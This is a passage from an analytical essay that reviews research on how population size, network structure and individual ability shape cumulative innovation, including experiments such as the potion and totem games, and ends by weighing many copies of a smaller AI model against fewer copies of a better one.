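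All of these data, whichever side they favour, also share a mismatch with Henrich's model. The model describes how skilled each individual is, while archaeologists usually have only the tools of a whole group, as Derex and Mesoudi (2020) point out in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*. A larger group may own more kinds of tool simply because it contains more inventors, even if none of its members is more skilled, according to *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (2023). That would still be a benefit of size for innovation, but not the one in Henrich's formula.

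Estimating prehistoric populations is harder still. Powell, Shennan and Thomas used genetic data to estimate when each region of the world reached the population density that Europe had at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, then checked whether art and complex tools appeared there around then. The dates matched in sub-Saharan Africa, North Africa and the Levant, but not in southern, northern or central Asia. Vaesen and colleagues cite newer genetic estimates in which the new behaviour appeared in Africa while populations were shrinking, and in Europe when they were at a historic low. Henrich and colleagues reply that genetic methods cannot easily distinguish a change in population size from a change in how much groups mixed. They add that Powell and colleagues relied only on regions with good evidence of mixing. That precaution is reasonable, but it means that only the three matching regions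 support the claim.

### Cities and languages

Patents are more direct evidence about the rate of innovation than toolkits, because they measure what people invent in a given year, while a toolkit accumulates over centuries. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, found that measures of innovation and wealth creation grow faster than a city's population, roughly in proportion to population to the power of 1.2. At that rate, a city twice as large produces about 2.3 times as much, or 15 per cent more per resident.

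Other things besides learning could produce this pattern. Inventive people move to big cities, and firms put their research departments there. Henrich and colleagues accept that a full explanation has to include the division of labour. Their use of cities is also a little awkward, because in the same reply they mock testing the theory by counting the tools in American cities, where products circulate freely. They answer that unwritten know-how spreads much less easily than products do. That is plausible, but it means that the city figures mostly measure the advantage of being close together inside a connected country. These figures don't show that doubling the population of every city at once would raise patents per head by 15 per cent.

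Derex and Mesoudi also cite evidence from languages. In Polynesia, larger populations gain new words faster, and smaller ones lose words faster. But they describe the linguistic evidence overall as mixed, which doesn't surprise them, since speakers also favour what is easy to learn. Similarly, they set aside a study that found no more elaborate folk tales in larger populations, because complexity need not improve a story the way it may help a fishing net catch more fish.

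### Groups in the laboratory

Experiments let researchers decide who learns from whom. Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments by four teams in which larger groups did better, and two in which they did not.

In 2013 Derex and three colleagues had volunteers play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. All the players saw how to make a simple tool, an arrowhead, and a complex one, a fishing net, which earned a higher reward but was easier to get wrong. During the game, they could see how well others in their group had done and copy one of them. According to Wilks (2022), performance on both tools rose with group size, and only groups of 8 and 16 improved on the demonstrated arrowhead and kept their nets from getting worse.

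Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. Derex and colleagues (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answer that this calculation works only if group members behave independently. They estimate that a player alone would have an 80 per cent chance of making only arrowheads by the end of the game. The chance that every member does so is then 64 per cent for a pair but about 3 per cent for a group of 16. This fits the results, in which eight pairs but only one group of 16 ended the game with arrowheads alone. Individual players were slightly more likely to make nets in larger groups, but that difference could be due to chance. So the large groups kept the net mainly because they had more people who might keep it.

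Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014), in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, set up chains of volunteers in which each "generation" passed its work on to the next. In one experiment the volunteers drew a symbol with complicated graphics software, and in another they tied a difficult knot. Each generation had either one person or five, and newcomers in the five-person chains could learn from all five predecessors. The drawings in the five-person chains became more complex as the written instructions improved, and these chains were also more likely to retain the knot. Most newcomers in these chains copied the best performer without prompting, as Henrich's model assumes people do.

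Larger groups can also help learners by letting them combine what several people know. *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (Kempe and Mesoudi, 2014) tested this with a 100-piece jigsaw. Eighty students worked in ten chains of four generations, half with one person per generation and half with three. Each student started from scratch and had twelve minutes to complete as much as possible, without a picture of the finished puzzle but with the previous generation's partial puzzles in view. The number of connected pieces rose over the generations in the three-person chains and showed no upward trend in the one-person chains. Together, a generation's three puzzles also covered more distinct pieces in later generations, which suggests that students were picking up different parts from different predecessors. With only five chains of each kind, the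 experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Bell's (2015) study in Tonga has come closest to estimating α and β for a real skill outside the laboratory. According to Henrich and colleagues, Bell followed women learning an unfamiliar weaving technique and found that their abilities fitted a Gumbel distribution, with a few women much better than the rest. His estimates imply that the skill could decay if the teachers were not good enough. It had already died out once, after European contact, and weavers began to reconstruct it from a tattered specimen in a museum.

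### The paper planes

Both of the experiments that found no benefit used paper planes. Caldwell and Millen (2010) let volunteers watch one, two or three predecessors at work, and the number made no difference to how far the next planes flew. But everybody had the same total time, so people with more planes to study had less time for each. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, a much larger experiment with 543 students, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) gave students a minute and a half to study each plane. The chains ran for eight generations, and each student saw every plane from the previous generation, either one, two or four. Students in a separate group worked alone and built eight planes in a row.

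Between the first and last generation, the average flight grew by 1.21 metres in the chains with one plane to look at and by 0.22 metres in those with two, and shrank by 0.23 metres in those with four. The changes in the two-plane and four-plane chains are too small to distinguish from no change. The students working alone gained 1.38 metres, but they had eight attempts each, while students in the chains had one.

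The larger groups should have had an advantage, since their first generation produced a wider range of planes and a better best plane. To find out what went wrong, Fay and colleagues photographed the planes and rated 1,449 pairs of pictures for how closely each plane resembled its predecessors. In every type of chain, the farther a plane had flown, the more closely students copied it. But the more planes they saw, the less their own resembled the earlier ones. The researchers suspect that several designs, each with its own folds and flight distance, overwhelmed working memory, which holds only about four items. Planes in the larger groups also had more folds, so the researchers acknowledge that students may have been combining features from different designs, which would make faithful copying harder.

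### When numbers help

Derex and Mesoudi argue that the plane experiment is not a test of Henrich's model, because students had to study every predecessor and could not choose one. In the model, a learner in a population of a thousand still copies a single person. The plane experiment instead varied how many examples each learner had to take in, and having to take in more can be harmful even if a larger population is useful. This is a fair defence of the model, but real learners have to find the best example, and searching takes attention. In the experiments with nets and knots, the researchers did part of the searching by showing people each other's scores. So the evidence that larger groups do better comes largely from settings where good work was easy to identify.

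The effect of population size also depends on the task. Each correctly joined piece brings a jigsaw closer to completion, whoever joined it. The folds of a paper plane depend on one another, so a wing from one good design may fly badly with the nose of another. Kempe and Mesoudi give this as the likely reason why their groups improved and Caldwell and Millen's did not. It also agrees with simulations by Querbes and his co-authors, in which a larger population lost its advantage as the parts of a skill became more interdependent.

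Task difficulty may also matter, and Henrich and colleagues suggest it explains Caldwell and Millen's result. Students working alone improved their planes as much as any chain did, so one person could make that much progress by trial and error. Larger groups should help most with techniques like the fishing net, which most players abandoned when left to themselves. An easy task would explain why larger groups gained nothing, but not why they did worse than chains of single learners, so overload or bad combinations probably contributed.

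The largest of these experimental groups had 16 members, and most had five or fewer. The experiments support the idea that a few more people help, but they don't show how innovation scales in populations of thousands or millions. Only the field data cover populations that large, and there the effect is clearest among peoples who differ enormously in size and whose borders roughly match the limits of their contacts. Population size is a much poorer guide for a Shoshone band, which could learn about baskets and bows from its neighbours however small it was.

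## Does it matter who learns from whom?

In Henrich's model every extra contact helps, but Muthukrishna and Henrich add that very dense contact has a drawback, because everyone copies the same few successes. Copying saves time if those successes are the best possible solutions, but if better ones exist, the group may never find them.

Henrich's formula measures skill as a single number, so a population that copies its best net-maker always moves in the right direction. Researchers who study problem solving usually picture a problem as a landscape instead, where each point is a possible solution and its height is how well that solution works. An easy problem is a single smooth hill, where any upward step leads towards the top. A hard problem is rugged, with many peaks of different heights, and people who accept only improvements get stuck on whichever peak they climb first. The skills that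 Querbes and colleagues simulated are rugged in this sense, since changing one component upsets several others.

### The potion experiment

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested whether a group can have too many links between its members. They gave 144 students in Montpellier a computer game, now known as the potion task, about developing a remedy for a virus. Each player started with six ingredients and mixed three at a time, with repeats allowed, which makes 56 possible mixtures. Players had 72 turns of 25 seconds each and earned money according to their total score.

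The six ingredients came in two types of three, though the players did not know this. The ingredients of each type were worth 6, 8 and 10 points. The computer added up the values in a mixture, doubled the sum if all three ingredients were different, and halved it if the mixture contained both types. The two best mixtures therefore used all three ingredients of one type, and each scored 48. A player who tried to get from one to the other by swapping one ingredient at a time would score lower along the way, because even replacing the weakest ingredient with the best one of the other type cut the score to 28.

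Each of the two best mixtures also gave the player a new ingredient, A1 or B1. The best mixture containing A1 led to A2, the best one containing A2 led to A3, and the B path worked the same way. Every mixture with a new ingredient earned a bonus of 90 per cent of the best score one level down, so a player who already had A1 lost points by going back to look for B1. After the third level, the mixture that produced A4 required B3 and the one that produced B4 required A3, so nobody could get further without both A3 and B3.

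Derex and Boyd divided the students into 24 groups of six. In the fully connected groups, every player saw after each turn what the other five had mixed, how it had scored and any ingredient it had produced. The partially connected groups consisted of three pairs, and for the first 36 turns players saw only their partner's results. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three turns, then returned to their own pair for three turns before the next visit began. Each player made one visit.

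| Groups that found | Fully connected (of 12) | Partially connected (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 | 11 |
| B3 | 4 | 8 |
| Both | 0 | 7 |

All seven groups that found both ingredients combined them and reached the fourth level, and all seven were partially connected. If the arrangement had made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 440.

The fully connected groups did better early on but then stalled, producing their best remedy after 35 turns on average. Players copied quickly, taking up a new ingredient within two turns of its discovery in almost 70 per cent of cases. In a fully connected group, this soon put all six players on the same path. Players in pairs copied just as eagerly, but a discovery could at first spread to only one other person.

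In three of the five partially connected groups that failed, all the pairs happened to take the same path, so visitors brought nothing new. That is as many as expected by chance, since three pairs choosing at random between two paths would agree a quarter of the time. In the other two groups, pairs that had started on different paths converged on the more rewarding one after they met. Separation can only preserve differences that arise in some other way. If each pair had a 90 per cent chance of choosing path A, all three would agree in 73 per cent of groups, and splitting people up would achieve little.

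Derex and Boyd designed the game so that players had to develop two lines of work separately and then combine them. The experiment shows what happens in such cases, but not how common they are. Derex and Boyd give some real examples, such as the bench vise, which combines a screw with a lever.

### When do dense networks win?

An earlier simulation had a similar result. Lazer and Friedman (2007) had agents work on rugged problems in a fully connected network or in a lattice, where each agent was linked only to its nearest neighbours. The lattice did better in the long run. But Mason and Watts (2012) found the opposite with people. Their volunteers searched a two-dimensional map for the most rewarding spot, in eight different networks, and did better in efficient networks, where news reaches everybody in few steps.

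Derex and Boyd attribute the disagreement to the map. A player could jump to any spot on it in one move, so a single lucky guess could move a group off a low peak. But players can't reach A3 with one lucky guess, because they must make A1 and A2 first.

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found another explanation in the rule people use for copying. They simulated 100 agents, each trying to improve a string of 15 digits. At each of 200 steps, an agent looked at three or nine of its contacts and considered either the solution with the highest score or the most common solution. If that beat its own solution, the agent adopted it. Otherwise it changed one of its own digits, keeping the change if it helped. Barkoczi and Galesic repeated this in ten networks, including those from the earlier studies.

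On rugged problems, which have many peaks, agents who copied the best solution did better in sparse networks, and agents who copied the most common solution did better in dense ones. Copying the best spreads a solution fast, and dense links speed this up, so the whole group soon ends up on a mediocre peak. Copying the most common solution is slower, because a new solution has few followers at first. Agents keep experimenting in the meantime, and dense links help spread the good results. Looking at three contacts worked better than looking at nine, because agents who saw less took longer to find something worth copying and so experimented for longer. On a problem with a single peak, agents reached the top under every rule, and copying the best was fastest.

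In Vaesen's simulation, copying the most common solution made population size irrelevant. It does better here because agents switch only if the popular solution beats their own. Barkoczi and Galesic got the same reversal on the kind of map that Mason and Watts used, so changing the copying rule can produce both results on the same kind of problem. Mason and Watts's volunteers were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts shared. That resembles copying the most common solution, but nobody knows exactly what rule they followed.

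The explanation fits a later experiment. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020), Brackbill and Centola ran 16 competitions in which data scientists worked on difficult statistical modelling problems. Participants adopted a solution only if it was better than their own, and the groups with less efficient networks found better solutions in every trial. This is good evidence for sparse networks because the task was close to real technical work.

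Dense links are more useful when people do something other than copy. In an experiment with 16-person networks, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, found that tightly clustered contacts led people to gather more varied facts but propose less varied theories. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents can either copy a neighbour's solution or combine their different skills to look for a new one. Sparse networks did better when agents mostly copied, and dense ones when they mostly collaborated. Groups that only copied often did worse than the same agents working independently. Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Multidisciplinary learning through collective performance favors decentralization*, studied teams whose members each do one part of a larger job, and found that more interaction helped when a team was refining its work, though the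 effects were modest.

A dense network works better when the problem is easy, the deadline is short, people are pooling facts and skills, or they are slow to adopt each other's answers. A sparse network works better when the problem is rugged and everyone is quick to copy the leader.

### How much separation is best?

In the potion task, a player could click on another player's ingredient and read how to make it, so even a pair never lost anything it knew, whereas real pairs do forget. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) included this risk in a simulation of 600 people, who lived either in one population or in 5, 10 or 60 equal groups. Inventions formed a branching tree. A person could start with A or B, develop A into AA or AB, and so on, with each added letter marking an increase in complexity. At each step, people had a small chance of inventing something that built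 on their most complex item. Then they copied the others in their group, sometimes ending up with a simpler version by mistake, and occasionally visited another group.

A setting called r determined how much variety an invention required. To build on an item of complexity C, a person had to know at least C^r different items. When r is 1, someone who has followed a single branch always knows enough. Building on an item of complexity 5 takes eight items when r is 1.3 and thirteen when r is 1.6. Someone who has followed only one branch knows five, and must learn the others from people who followed other branches.

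The single population of 600 did best with r at 1, five groups of 120 with r at 1.3, and ten groups of 60 with r at 1.6. Sixty groups of ten were always too small to hold on to complex items. Visits helped only if they were rare. When Derex and colleagues raised the chance of a visit from 1 per cent per step to as much as 10 per cent, the ten groups came to know the same things and ended up with simpler technology. The best degree of separation therefore depends on how much new work relies on combining different lines of old work, and on copying errors, which are the main reason small groups do badly in this model.

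Even rare contact with a larger group can greatly increase the number of tools a small group keeps. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues, 2023) simulates a group of 200 people that invents tools and occasionally loses them. Alone, the group keeps about 40 kinds of tool. When it is in contact with a group of 400, and only a few people in every million cross over at each step, it keeps about 135. By the model's formula, an isolated group would need about 370 people to keep that many. About 55 of the 135 tools are found only in the smaller group, more than its total when it was alone. Some came from the larger group, which then lost them. Others are the smaller group's own inventions, which rarely spread because few of its members travel.

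This simulation supports Henrich and colleagues' complaint about census figures, since an ethnographer could easily miss contact this rare. But the model treats every tool as independent of the others, so it doesn't cover combining them.

More contact can also change what a group is good at. In a simulation from the 2019 paper *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, people with few contacts kept many kinds of skill but were not very good at any of them. Once they averaged about five contacts, they suddenly became much more proficient but kept fewer kinds of skill.

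Some hunter-gatherers seem to live between isolation and full contact. According to the review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, the BaYaka use 32 medicinal plants, but no single person knows all of them. The knowledge is spread across camps that occasionally exchange some of it. Derex and Boyd suggest that increasing contact between previously separate peoples may help explain the rapid technical change of the Upper Palaeolithic. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* makes a similar case, noting that materials and artefacts travelled more than 100 kilometres only sporadically in the Middle Palaeolithic but regularly in the Upper. Better technology could also have made longer journeys possible, so the dates alone don't show which came first.

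### Separate first, share later

Smaldino and colleagues (2024) argue that many of these findings reflect one principle, which they call transient diversity. A group solves hard problems better if it keeps exploring several solutions for a while before settling on one. Sparse links, small samples and occasional visits all delay agreement. This would explain why a dense network of cautious copiers can do as well as a sparse network of eager ones. Barkoczi and Galesic likewise found that groups did worst when the network and the copying rule both sped up agreement or both slowed it.

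The diversity has to give way to sharing at some point, or nobody benefits from it. Barkoczi and Galesic's agents who only experimented on their own never got stuck as a group, but they couldn't pass on what they found, and they ended up behind agents who also learned from each other. Waiting to share also slows early progress. In the potion task, the partially connected groups lagged behind until visits began, and the fully connected groups would have won if the game had ended at turn 36.

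Changing who learns from whom over time may be better than any fixed network. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, review research in which networks that gradually became denser could beat every fixed structure, because people first explored alone and then pooled their findings. They also report that copying only part of someone's solution helps preserve variety.

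People may not do this unprompted. In a talk about a search game like the one he and Watts used, Mason (2011) described a social dilemma in which each player earned more by copying a good spot somebody else had found, but the group did better if its members explored.

### What to send, and to whom

These studies all change who is linked to whom, or when the links are open. Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, also controlled what passed along the links. Their simulated agents play a version of the online game Little Alchemy 2, which has 720 elements. They start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time. Water and fire make steam, for example, which they can then use in other combinations. Ten agents play for 150 steps, and the group's score is the number of different elements that at least one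 of them has made. The agents favour combinations likely to produce elements with many further uses, a rule that earlier research found best predicted human players' choices.

After each step, agents can receive records of one another's attempts. A record lets the receiver use the elements in it for only one step. To keep an element, an agent must make it itself. Each agent can take in at most 20 records per step, so agents can't share everything with everyone.

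Colas and colleagues wrote each sharing rule as a short program that examines what every agent knows and decides which records go to whom. For 200 rounds, a language model proposed programs, either improving on the better ones so far or trying something quite different, and the researchers scored each program over 30 simulated games. They ran this search five times. For comparison, they tested five standard arrangements: no sharing, fixed pairs, pairs with occasional visits in the style of Derex and Boyd, a random network, and random broadcasting up to the 20-record limit.

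The five standard arrangements scored between 66 and 70 elements, so sharing random records brought almost no benefit in any network. The best program from each search beat the best standard arrangement by 33 per cent on average, and the best of them all beat it by 37 per cent. Other network designs also fell well short of these programs, including one in which agents worked alone for three rounds and then shared with everyone for one round.

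To find out where the gain came from, Colas and colleagues took the 20 best programs from each of five runs and replayed their schedules. The same agents sent the same number of records to the same receivers at the same steps, but the computer picked the records at random. The average score fell from 88 to 67, about what agents achieved without sharing. Randomizing the records in the same way for the 20 worst programs from each run changed the score by less than one element.

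Some successful programs sent only elements that few agents had. Some gave priority to elements that had proved useful as ingredients, or to recipes for which the receiver already had one ingredient. Across about 1,000 programs, the strongest predictor of a high score was a preference for recent discoveries. The amount of new information agents received made no difference. One of the best programs also warned agents about failed combinations they were in a position to try, but among the 1,000 programs this kind of targeting was associated with lower scores.

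These results suggest that visits in the potion task helped when they brought players something they lacked and could use. Visits were useless in the three groups where every pair had taken the same path. Separating people makes useful exchanges more likely, but a program that can check what the receiver lacks can arrange them directly. This matters more because attention is limited, so each redundant record takes the place of a useful one. Having too much to look at was also a likely reason Fay and colleagues' volunteers built worse paper planes after studying four earlier ones.

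Network shape may still matter, because the test randomised the content but kept the links. Colas and colleagues leave to later work which other features of the programs matter. Three of the five best programs divided the agents into groups, and two of those moved from sharing within groups to sharing between them. One of these two reserved 16 of an agent's 20 places for its own group until 60 per cent of the game was over, and 8 after that. The standard arrangements also had a disadvantage that human networks don't have, because they sent records at random, whereas players in the potion task could look through each other's discoveries and take the best.

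Colas and colleagues also see signs of transient diversity in their results, but the measurements are weak and show the opposite pattern. In the better programs, the choice of content made agents' knowledge slightly more alike early in the game and slightly less alike later. The two programs that kept groups apart at first are better evidence for transient diversity.

The advantage of the best programs seems to grow with group size. It was 17 per cent with 6 agents and 49 per cent with 20, although the search had used only groups of ten. If this trend continued, good routing would matter most in very large groups, but nobody has tested groups larger than 20. The programs also worked with agents that combined elements at random and with agents run by a language model, where the gain was 16 per cent.

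Good routing is also much easier in this game than in research. Each program had access to everything every agent knew, and the rules of the game never changed. Checking whether an agent already has steam takes one line of code, but somebody has to understand the work of two laboratories to tell whether one could use the other's result.

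## How much does individual ability matter?

Somebody has to understand the work of two laboratories to tell whether one could use the other's result, and some people are better at this than others. In the cultural-evolution account, such differences play a small part in innovation. "To be an innovator, it's better to be social rather than smart," Muthukrishna said in the LSE press release *our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016). He granted that people's raw skills vary, but thought exposure to new and different ideas was what set a Steve Jobs apart from everybody else.

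An AI developer with a fixed amount of computing power can run many instances of a small model or fewer instances of a better one. Muthukrishna's remark seems to favour many instances of the small model.

### The case for numbers

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Muthukrishna and Henrich quote as an opponent, holds that complex ideas arise when "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity". In the collective-brain theory, the world is too complicated for most such ideas to arise this way. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (2022), people understand only part of how most things around them work and overestimate how much they understand. With this partial understanding, they can still make small improvements to a technique by copying selectively, as the archer did with his uncle's bow, but large leaps usually come from accidents or from combining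 existing ideas. If that is right, bringing more ideas into contact should do more for innovation than making any one person cleverer. The cases of simultaneous discovery also support this, at least for big problems.

*The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) tested this with a computer game. Players started with six basic resources and could combine up to four items at a time. Two bunches of fibres made string, for example, and a bough, a string and a stone tool made a hand axe. With an axe, players could cut logs, which took at least eight inventions to reach. With logs, they could build a totem pole, which earned most of the points. Sixty students played alone for 45 minutes. Another sixty played in groups of six, where members could look up what the others had made and how.

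Only 18 per cent of the lone players built a totem, against 87 per cent of those in groups. The best of the sixty lone players scored 1,250, and 70 per cent of the people in groups did at least as well. So a person of ordinary ability who could learn from five others usually matched the best person working alone. Each group of six also had six times as much total working time, and Derex and Boyd did not test whether one person would have caught up in four and a half hours. Still, a laboratory is unlikely to produce a much clearer demonstration of the collective brain.

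### Students against bots

Derex and Boyd also ran the game with bots, simple programs that chose items at random. Some bots worked alone, while others worked in groups of six and could immediately use one another's discoveries. Each bot made 188 attempts, the same number as the average student, but never repeated a combination. Students repeated combinations in about half of their attempts.

| Average score | Alone | In a group of six |
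|---|---|---|
| Random bots | 51 | 99 |
| Students | 181 | 1,461 |

Students scored three and a half times as much as bots when both worked alone, and about fifteen times as much when both worked in groups. Being in a group roughly doubled a bot's score and multiplied a student's by eight. A lone student also scored nearly twice as much as a bot in a group of six. If the advantages of being a student and being in a group had simply multiplied, students in groups would have scored only about 350, so each advantage considerably increased the effect of the other.

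The scoring exaggerates this somewhat. Players got 15 points for each new item, while a totem was worth from 50 to more than 7,000 points, so scores rise steeply once a team can build one. Almost no bots got that far, even in groups. Real techniques often have thresholds too, since completing half the steps in building a kayak doesn't provide half the benefit.

Students did better because they searched a smaller space. On their first try, the 60 lone students came up with only 20 of the 209 possible combinations, where 60 random picks would have covered about 52. None of the 20 worked, but the students' success rate rose during the game as they learned what the items were good for. Having the same intuitions made them less varied, but on average five of the six members of a group were still the first in their group to find at least one thing.

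The bots had no understanding, so the comparison shows that ordinary human reasoning is far better than none, but not how much a brilliant student adds to a group of average ones. Derex and Boyd's game rewarded everyday intuitions about axes and string, so they expect a smaller gap on tasks such as building a real kayak, where it is harder to see why something works.

### Cleverness or knowledge?

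Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025), in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, asked how much of the students' advantage came from semantic knowledge. This is what people know about things and their uses, such as that sharp stones cut and plant fibres bind.

In the experiment, 1,243 people played a shortened version of the totem game online, some alone and some in groups of six. Half saw pictures of items such as stones and branches, and the other half saw abstract symbols, but the underlying recipes were the same. By the researchers' regression estimate, groups with pictures discovered roughly 70 per cent more kinds of item. People with symbols did no better than random bots, and those in groups gained less from one another than the bots did.

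Yaman and colleagues' experiment shows that reasoning without relevant knowledge can achieve very little. Their conclusion that human innovation owes its efficiency mainly to culturally accumulated knowledge, and not to general intelligence, is a little too strong. The recipes make sense because of how real stones and branches behave, so replacing the objects with symbols removed most of what a clever player could have reasoned from, and ten minutes left little time to find new patterns.

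Their simulation shows how knowledge and contact might reinforce each other over generations. A hundred simulated individuals combine items, each using a small neural network that learns which kinds of item go together. An individual that finds red paint works on a log becomes more likely to try blue paint, because the two are similar. Individuals can also copy a recipe from the most successful member of the population. When some die, the offspring of more successful individuals replace them. The offspring inherit the parent's network but start with only the six basic items.

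Populations with only the networks did about as well as populations that could only copy, and both soon stopped improving. Populations with both abilities built up about twice as many kinds of item as those that could only copy. Every recipe an individual copied also trained its network, which then made better guesses about new combinations. Further training on saved records of many sessions could improve a language model's guesses in the same way.

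The experiment with people also bears on whether the advantages of knowledge and company multiply. Each person found about 40 per cent more items in groups, and about a third fewer when symbols replaced the pictures. The regression measured effects as proportions and showed no reliable interaction between the two, which is what one would expect if the advantages simply multiply. For the number of different items a whole group found, pictures helped most in groups whose members copied one another a lot. The experiment did not control how much a group copied, so the cause could be something else about those groups.

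Yaman and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge also has a drawback, since people who know what things are normally for may never try the unusual combination that works.

### Something worth copying

*Beyond social learning*, a review by Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021), describes an experiment in which bumblebees had to pull a string to get food. Almost no bee worked out the trick alone, but when one bee in a colony knew it, most of the colony's foragers eventually learned it. The colony could spread and keep a technique, but it still needed an inventor.

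Singh and colleagues don't deny that faithful copying is essential to cumulative culture, but they argue that researchers' focus on it has distracted them from other requirements. One is guided variation, the ability to produce variants that are better than chance. Another is flexibility, since even perfect copying is useless to someone who won't give up an inferior habit. They also cite theoretical work in which the factors that produce new traits matter at least as much as those that preserve old ones. Invention mattered little in Lewis and Laland's simulation, but their model did not allow for gifted inventors.

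Ability may also determine what kinds of invention a population can make. Perry, Carter and colleagues (2021), in *Not by transmission alone*, suggest that small variations on a known behaviour are more common across species than recombinations, which are in turn more common than ideas that open up a new space of possibilities. Some species may be capable only of small variations. They say the evidence on animals is too sparse to settle this. If they are right, a larger population of such animals would produce more small variations but still never combine two tools.

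### When a leading scientist dies

Achievement varies much more in science than in a game for students. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) reports that publications, grants and citations are distributed extremely unequally, and that only a tiny minority of scientists do much to advance knowledge through their papers. This inequality doesn't by itself show that scientists differ greatly in ability, because results can be very unequal even among equally able people. In Henrich's model, all learners have the same chance of doing well, and the best of a thousand still ends up far ahead of the average. Citations also vary enormously among an eminent scientist's own papers. Of the papers by deceased eminent scientists that the study used to map their fields, half received 35 citations or fewer and one received 6,598.

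A better test of whether a field depends on its star is what happens after the star dies. Azoulay and colleagues identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used a program that groups articles by subject to find the narrow fields each scientist worked in, then compared those fields with similar ones whose leading scientist had lived.

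After a star died, their former co-authors published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the field, while other researchers published about 9 per cent more. Together, the two groups published about 5 per cent more, though that figure is too imprecise to rule out no change. It also excludes the star's own papers, so it doesn't measure the change in the field's total output.

The additional papers were unusually good, judging by citations. The number among the most cited 1 per cent of their year rose by nearly 40 per cent, while the number in the less cited half did not increase reliably. Most of the additional papers came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the field before, and they drew less on the star's work. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had blocked outsiders by controlling funding or journals. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on National Institutes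 of Health grant panels in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. It seems more likely that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure, especially as the effect was largest after the deaths of the most accomplished stars.

So a field can do without any particular star, as Muthukrishna and Henrich would predict. A leader whom everybody follows may even hold a field back, just as the fully connected groups in the potion task got stuck after all taking the same path. But the people who filled the gap were able scientists from other fields, and their papers were often among the best in the literature. This shows that one talented person can replace another, but it doesn't show that a larger number of mediocre people could have done the same work. Their old fields may also have lost something when they moved, which the study doesn't measure.

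### Where talent comes from

Muthukrishna and Henrich respond to examples of genius by arguing that the network produces the genius too. Einstein evaluated devices for synchronising clocks at a patent office, and clocks later appeared in his thought experiments. He also travelled regularly and befriended the leading physicists of his day. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite experiments in which people who had lived in several cultures were better at finding the link between apparently unrelated words, such as "manners", "round" and "tennis", which all go with "table". They similarly attribute the large rise in IQ scores over time to societies giving their members better mental tools.

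The semantic-knowledge study supports this reply, since much of what made its players inventive was knowledge they had inherited from other people. But ability is just as useful when it comes from other people. A language model is an especially literal product of a collective brain, because it learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, and it may still be much better or worse at research than another model trained on similar text.

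Muthukrishna and Henrich's own theory also requires able individuals at the start. In their simulations of the evolution of brains and social learning, the conditions that made cumulative culture likely included "smart ancestors" as well as faithful copying and sociality. These ancestors were good at learning on their own, and so built up knowledge that was worth copying.

### More instances or a better model?

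People who argue about genius and networks often confuse three claims: that ability doesn't matter, that it matters less than numbers, and that ability and numbers multiply each other's effects. These claims lead to different advice for a developer deciding how to allocate its computing power.

None of the evidence suggests that individual ability doesn't matter, so it doesn't support running as many instances as possible of the cheapest model. Random bots gained little from working together, and Muthukrishna says only that social contact matters more than individual ability.

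Whether more learners can make up for lower ability depends on the size of the gap. Six students who shared their discoveries did better than nearly any student alone, but a single student did better than six bots. Henrich's formula gives a rough estimate of the tradeoff. Suppose that better reasoning reduces α, the amount by which a typical learner falls short of the person copied. With β at 1, lowering α by 2 speeds up improvement as much as having 7.4 times as many learners. Lowering it by 4 is equivalent to having 55 times as many, and by 10, about 22,000 times as many. A developer could therefore compensate for a slightly weaker model by running more instances, but a large gap would require more computers than it has.

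In that calculation, ability and numbers are substitutes. They reinforce each other if ability also increases β, the spread of results, because the formula multiplies β by the logarithm of the population. The experiments fit reinforcement better than substitution. Being in a group and reasoning at least multiplied each other's effects in the totem game, as did being in a group and knowledge in the online version. Reinforcement is the best supported of the three claims, but both experiments used groups of only six, and nobody knows whether it holds for groups of thousands.

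If it does hold, the choice depends on how many instances the developer already has. Suppose a better model costs twice as much to run, so the same budget pays for half as many instances, and suppose output is ability multiplied by the logarithm of the number of instances. Going from 16 instances to 8 cuts the logarithm by a quarter, so the better model must be a third more able to compensate. Going from 1,000 to 500 cuts it by only a tenth, so the better model needs to be only 11 per cent more able. A developer with few instances will therefore often gain more by adding instances, while one with many will usually gain more by improving the model. The threshold would be lower still if extra instances mostly repeated what the others had already tried.

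Testing a model on its own can therefore understate what it would contribute to a group. In the totem game, the students' lead over the bots was four times as large in groups as between individuals.

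## What does the account predict for many copies of one model?

Copies of one AI model meet some conditions of the cultural-evolution account better than others. A developer can run as many copies as its computers allow, and the copies can reproduce files exactly, but they vary little. How well they can tell good ideas from bad ones depends on the problem. Writers who expect the most from populations of copies emphasize numbers and copying, while researchers who developed the account worry about the lack of variety.

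### Bostrom's copy clan and Patel's automated firm

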